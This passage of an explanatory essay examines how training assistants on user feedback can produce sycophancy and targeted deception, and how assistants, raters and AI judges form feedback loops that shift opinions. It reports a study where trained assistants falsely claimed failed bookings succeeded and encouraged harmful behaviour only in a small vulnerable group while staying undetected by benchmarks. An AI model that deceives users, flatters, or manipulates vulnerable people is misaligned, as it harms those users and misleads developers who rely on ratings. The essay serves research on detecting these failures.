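Ratings can also go wrong when nearly everyone gives sensible ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained assistants on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and some gave high ratings to encouragement.
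- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the error.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation made those who tried it enjoy it at first.
- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their views.

The researchers started with a small Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and rated the answers. The researchers then trained the assistant on conversations with especially high or low ratings, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from comparisons between answers. They collected new ratings on the updated assistant and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

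When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the assistant learned to give them within a few rounds, and the answers became more extreme as training continued. In the booking conversations, for example, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. This was a complete feedback loop, because each version of the assistant produced the answers that users rated next. OpenAI withdrew the April update after a few days, which left little time for such a loop to start.

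In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. Background details suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and treated everyone else normally. The researchers report that the result didn't depend on describing those users as gullible.

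Some hypothetical approval rates show why training leads there:

| How the assistant behaves | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the assistant had to treat everyone alike, honesty would easily give the best average. Once it can tell the groups apart, harming the 2% gives the best average instead. A developer who saw only the last column would mistake the harm for a small improvement.

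Average approval would be a poor way to detect the harm even if the harmed users objected. If approval among the 2% fell to zero, the average would drop from 78.8% to 78.4%. The developer would need about 160,000 ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The groups at risk in real products may be much smaller than 2%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. If everyone rated equally often, a change in that group's ratings could move the average by at most 0.07 percentage points. In *Who's in Charge?*, fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

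Standard tests didn't reliably expose the problem in the simulation. Training on harmful ratings often had no effect on scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark, and when only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained assistant's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking instead. The researchers recommend checking conversations like those used in training, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

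### What simulated users can't show

The experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful answers, because the researchers chose that number. They also wrote the instructions that made some users reward encouragement, and gave those users recognisable backgrounds. Real users may give fewer clues, or clues that mean different things in different conversations.

The simulated users rated every answer, but in real training the influence of vulnerable people would also depend on how often they rate answers. Real users can also change their minds, seek advice elsewhere or leave, which the single-answer therapy conversations did not include.

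Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small fraction of real users give such ratings, because training may lead a model to find and exploit those users. This is a reasonable argument that it could happen, but it doesn't establish that it happened with GPT-4o. The update's flattery was widespread enough for ordinary users to notice within a weekend, so it wasn't a clear case of behaviour hidden from the majority.

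### Agreeableness in later models

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

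These tests measure sycophancy directly, which the April tests didn't. But if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, both would share its mistakes. Graders can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on grades from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

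In October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. Experts can recognise harm in responses that users rate highly, so their judgements are a useful check on those ratings.

Better ratings wouldn't remove every source of agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, in 14 models, inserting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

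Companies also still have reasons to care whether users come back. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent, but also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

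Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, and that some of them were protesting the decision. These users may have been loyal because the model served them well or because they had come to depend on its approval, and a high rating from them would look the same in either case.

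## Conversation logs and the influence of assistants on raters

An assistant can change the preferences and opinions of the people who rate it. The people who protested against GPT-4o's retirement may have come to like its answers by using it, and anyone who talks to an assistant every day may pick up some of its opinions. If these users' messages and ratings help train its successor, a view could become more common among raters because an earlier assistant expressed it.

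*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. It is harder to establish whether earlier models had already influenced those prompts.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. One assistant and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown number, and each gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. The assistant combines its own measurements with every user's current estimate and sends the result back to the users, who combine it with their own measurements. The users never talk to one another.

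The user and the assistant each mistakenly treat the other as independent evidence. Suppose a user's measurement is too high. The user reports a high estimate, the assistant's answer rises a little, and the user takes the higher answer as confirmation.

In the model, λ1 is the assistant's trust in each user and λ2 is each user's trust in the assistant. A trust of 1 means counting the other's estimate at full strength, and 0.1 means counting it at a tenth. Evidence from one user reaches the assistant with weight λ1 and then goes out to N − 1 users, who each give it weight λ2. One full circuit therefore multiplies its total weight by

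(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the true value. If it is above 1, the estimates settle on a false value. With 101 agents (one assistant and 100 users) and trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is exactly 1. Small changes in trust then decide the outcome:

| Trust on both sides | Multiplier per circuit | Total weight of an early measurement | Long-run estimate |
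|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | Levels off at about 5.3 times its original weight | True |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | Grows by the same amount each circuit | True, but users are overconfident |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | Grows faster with each circuit | False |

In the last row, measurements from the first ten circuits keep about 85% of the total weight no matter how many arrive later, so chance errors in them never average out.

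Qiu and colleagues call the condition for false beliefs relatively weak, but they also note that people tend to give each person's opinion less weight in a larger group, so having millions of users may not make the condition easier to meet. If the assistant simply averaged its users' estimates, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ2, whatever the number of users. The loop would then run away only if users gave the assistant's estimate more than full weight. A reward model resembles this case because its scores depend on the share of raters who prefer an answer, so a million raters who split 60–40 produce about the same scores as a hundred who split the same way.

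The researchers also simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers. They had OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano model play 100 people with opinions from Reddit on topics such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, another copy of the model read all 100 opinions and combined them into one statement. The 100 agents, instructed to trust this "authority", then revised their views.

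On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on all four topics ended up near 0.1 or 0.9. For example, the agents started in two camps on the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, with an average of about 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Simple averaging would have left them in the middle, so the move to an extreme probably came from how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises and revises opinions. Real people might behave differently, especially if they saw new evidence, which the agents never did.

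### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through another website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. A language model then listed the concepts in each remaining conversation, such as "climate change", and software arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with similar ones on the same branch. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

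Their diversity measure takes two random concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ branch size) / log(tree size)

For concepts drawn from a tree of a million, diversity is 1 if no branch smaller than the whole tree contains any two of them, 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

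Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, or found more uses for the models as they gained experience. The diversity of all concepts, value-related or not, fell for both models.

The researchers put more emphasis on what happened when the website switched to a new version of a model. The trend in the main measure turned downward after all three switches they could study. Other measures mostly agreed, but for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update, several of the changes could easily have been due to chance, and one measure rose slightly.

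They also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time, language and other differences. All six versions of this analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time.

### Other explanations for the drops

Qiu and colleagues reason that most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the date of an update is evidence that the update caused it. But an update could bend the trend without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose half of the users discuss a wide range of political questions and the other half write stories about one fictional religion. If a new version is better at fiction and attracts more storytellers, the diversity of conversations falls although nobody has changed their mind.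 Following the same people over time removes this problem, but they could still start using the new version for different tasks.

The measure also records which topics people mention, not their opinions about them. People who argue for and against abortion rights both mention abortion, so their opinions could converge without reducing the measured diversity, or the diversity could fall while they still disagreed. The messages also don't show which of two answers a person would prefer, so the study provides little evidence about how preference data might change.

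Even if a new version did influence its users, a feedback loop would also require that the version had learned from people whom earlier versions had influenced. WildChat doesn't show what data OpenAI used to train each update.

An AI company could test whether an assistant influences how its users rate answers by randomly choosing which users get a new version and which keep the old one. Months later, it could survey both groups outside the chatbot and ask them to rate the same pairs of answers. Because the groups would have started out alike and lived through the same events, a difference in their ratings would show the new version's influence, provided the company also surveyed people who had stopped using it. To test whether that influence carries over to later assistants, the company could train two otherwise identical assistants, one on each group's ratings, and check whether they gave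 different answers.

Qiu and colleagues also recommend randomised trials and believe AI companies are best placed to run them. Outside researchers could try a smaller version with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some volunteers.

### Experiments on people's judgements

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that AI systems can change people's judgements. In the first experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers and showed its judgements to 50 new people, while another group saw other people's judgements.

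| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New participants, before seeing the AI's judgements | 49.9% |
| The same participants, first block of trials with the AI | 50.7% |
| The same participants, last block with the AI | 61.4% |
| Separate group, average while seeing other people's judgements | 51.5% |

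In each trial, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying its latest answer. Part of the effect came from participants' belief that the source was an AI. When the researchers described the AI as a person, the share in the last block reached only 55.3%.

The AI exaggerated the original bias because the answers were inconsistent. When a classifier can't tell which label fits a case, it can improve its accuracy by guessing the more common one. The AI chose "more sad" every time when it was trained on random labels of which 53% were "more sad". When the labels were accurate except for a 3% bias, its bias stayed at 3%. Inconsistent preference ratings could have a similar effect if a developer trains an assistant to always give the answer with the higher score.

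Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once. They didn't train a second AI on the new participants' answers, which would have shown whether the bias kept growing. The new participants' final bias was more than three times that of the original group, so a second AI would have had more bias to learn from. But the original participants had become less biased with practice, from 56.7% in their first block to 51.9% in later ones, and a longer experiment might have given people time to correct themselves.

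An AI's influence can also improve people's judgments. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked white men as the most likely financial managers.

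A related study suggests that a learned bias partly fades once the advice stops. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose a fictional disease from tissue samples, with help from an AI that always mislabelled samples with 40% dark cells. Students who got no information about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of these samples with its advice and 19% after the advice stopped. They misclassified only 5% and then 3% of the equally difficult samples with 60% dark cells. Students who learned beforehand that a fifth of the AI's advice was wrong misclassified fewer of the samples with 40% dark cells (13% and then 7%), though the difference between the groups after the advice stopped could have been due to chance.

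In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, people's decisions moved towards gender stereotypes when an AI's recommendations reinforced them and away from stereotypes when the recommendations challenged them. The result held in a second experiment with twice as many people per group.

Only *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) looked at moral opinions over a longer period. The researchers asked 53 people to rate how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale, then to discuss some of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and were 6.8 two weeks later. They rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness, and were 4.7 after two weeks.

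However, the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. Ratings in the comparison condition averaged close to the middle from the start, so they wouldn't show this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out as the explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been safer. Ordinary assistants don't usually have instructions to change someone's morals, so their influence could be much weaker.

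### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better can also pass on an earlier model's preferences without adopting them. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. The agencies that check for this manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). A New Scientist investigation, described in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), found that many people paid to train advanced models use chatbots for their tasks, against company rules.

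None of these reports gives a rate. Surveys do, but for written answers rather than preference ratings. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 of them had noticed answers from chatbots. They also cite an estimate that 30–40% of such workers used chatbots to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

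The rate of chatbot use could be lower for preference ratings, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one. It would also be harder to measure, because researchers most often noticed chatbot use from the style of the writing or from suspiciously fast work, and choosing an answer leaves no writing to examine.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much AI suggestions change people's labels. 410 online workers labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions, some with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama and some without. The suggestions didn't save time, but workers who saw them felt more confident and often adopted them, which significantly changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels to grade the AI models, the models scored higher than they did against labels from unassisted workers. An assistant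 could likewise appear to match human preferences better than it does because its raters had consulted a similar model.

Copying could also make an old preference hard to dislodge. Suppose most earlier raters preferred answer A to answer B, so a chatbot trained on their ratings always picks A. Tastes then change, and only 40% of people still prefer A. If 30% of raters copy the chatbot and the rest answer honestly, A gets 30% + 0.7 × 40%, or 58% of the votes, and the next chatbot will pick A too. The table shows how far real support for A must fall before B wins:

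| Share of raters who copy the chatbot | B wins once real support for A is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% or more | B can't win |

If the share of copiers stays the same, A's advantage doesn't grow from round to round. The honest raters limit the error, much as residents' crime reports did in the Oakland simulation.

### AI judges

Developers can also replace raters with AI judges on purpose. A judge trained on earlier preference data can apply those preferences to millions of new comparisons, even if people's tastes have changed.

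The judges can also come from other companies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes reward models whose preference data included labels from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. These judges followed much the same guidelines as the project's human annotators. A preference of one company's raters could therefore enter another company's reward model, even if none of the second company's raters shared it. Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same biases.

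AI judges haven't replaced people entirely. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic said workers at data companies select preferred outputs for Claude 3 and Claude 4. But outsiders still don't know how the work is divided between people and AI judges for the newest models.

### Written principles and checkable tasks

The loop should be weaker where the quality of an answer doesn't depend on opinion. For example, users' beliefs don't affect whether a program passes its tests. According to 凤凰网, software developers can use such tests to train a model by trial and error, but no objective test can decide whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for that kind of work.

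Qiu and colleagues mention abilities that models acquire independently of humans as one force against false consensus. In their model, though, extra evidence alone wouldn't be enough, because every agent already gets a fresh measurement at each step, and above the threshold the recycled evidence still outgrows it. The assistant would have to shift some weight from users' opinions to tests. In the example with trust of 0.11, halving the assistant's trust in its users would cut the multiplier from 1.21 to about 0.6, well below the threshold.

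Written principles are a weaker safeguard. They stay the same while ratings drift, and outsiders can read them if the company publishes them. But an AI judge still has to interpret a word like "respectful" in each conversation, and may rely on preferences it learned from earlier raters. The professionals who write the principles can also consult chatbots.

Another approach is to train models not to count the same evidence twice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models a piece of evidence followed by eight reports that repeated it. After ordinary training, the repetition shifted the models' confidence by the equivalent of a move from 50% to about 73% or more. Training that penalised such shifts reduced this to the equivalent of a move from 50% to about 52 or 53%, and the models still responded to new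 evidence. However, the test data were synthetic and always stated which reports were repeats. A chat log doesn't usually show whether a user's opinion came from an earlier conversation with an assistant.
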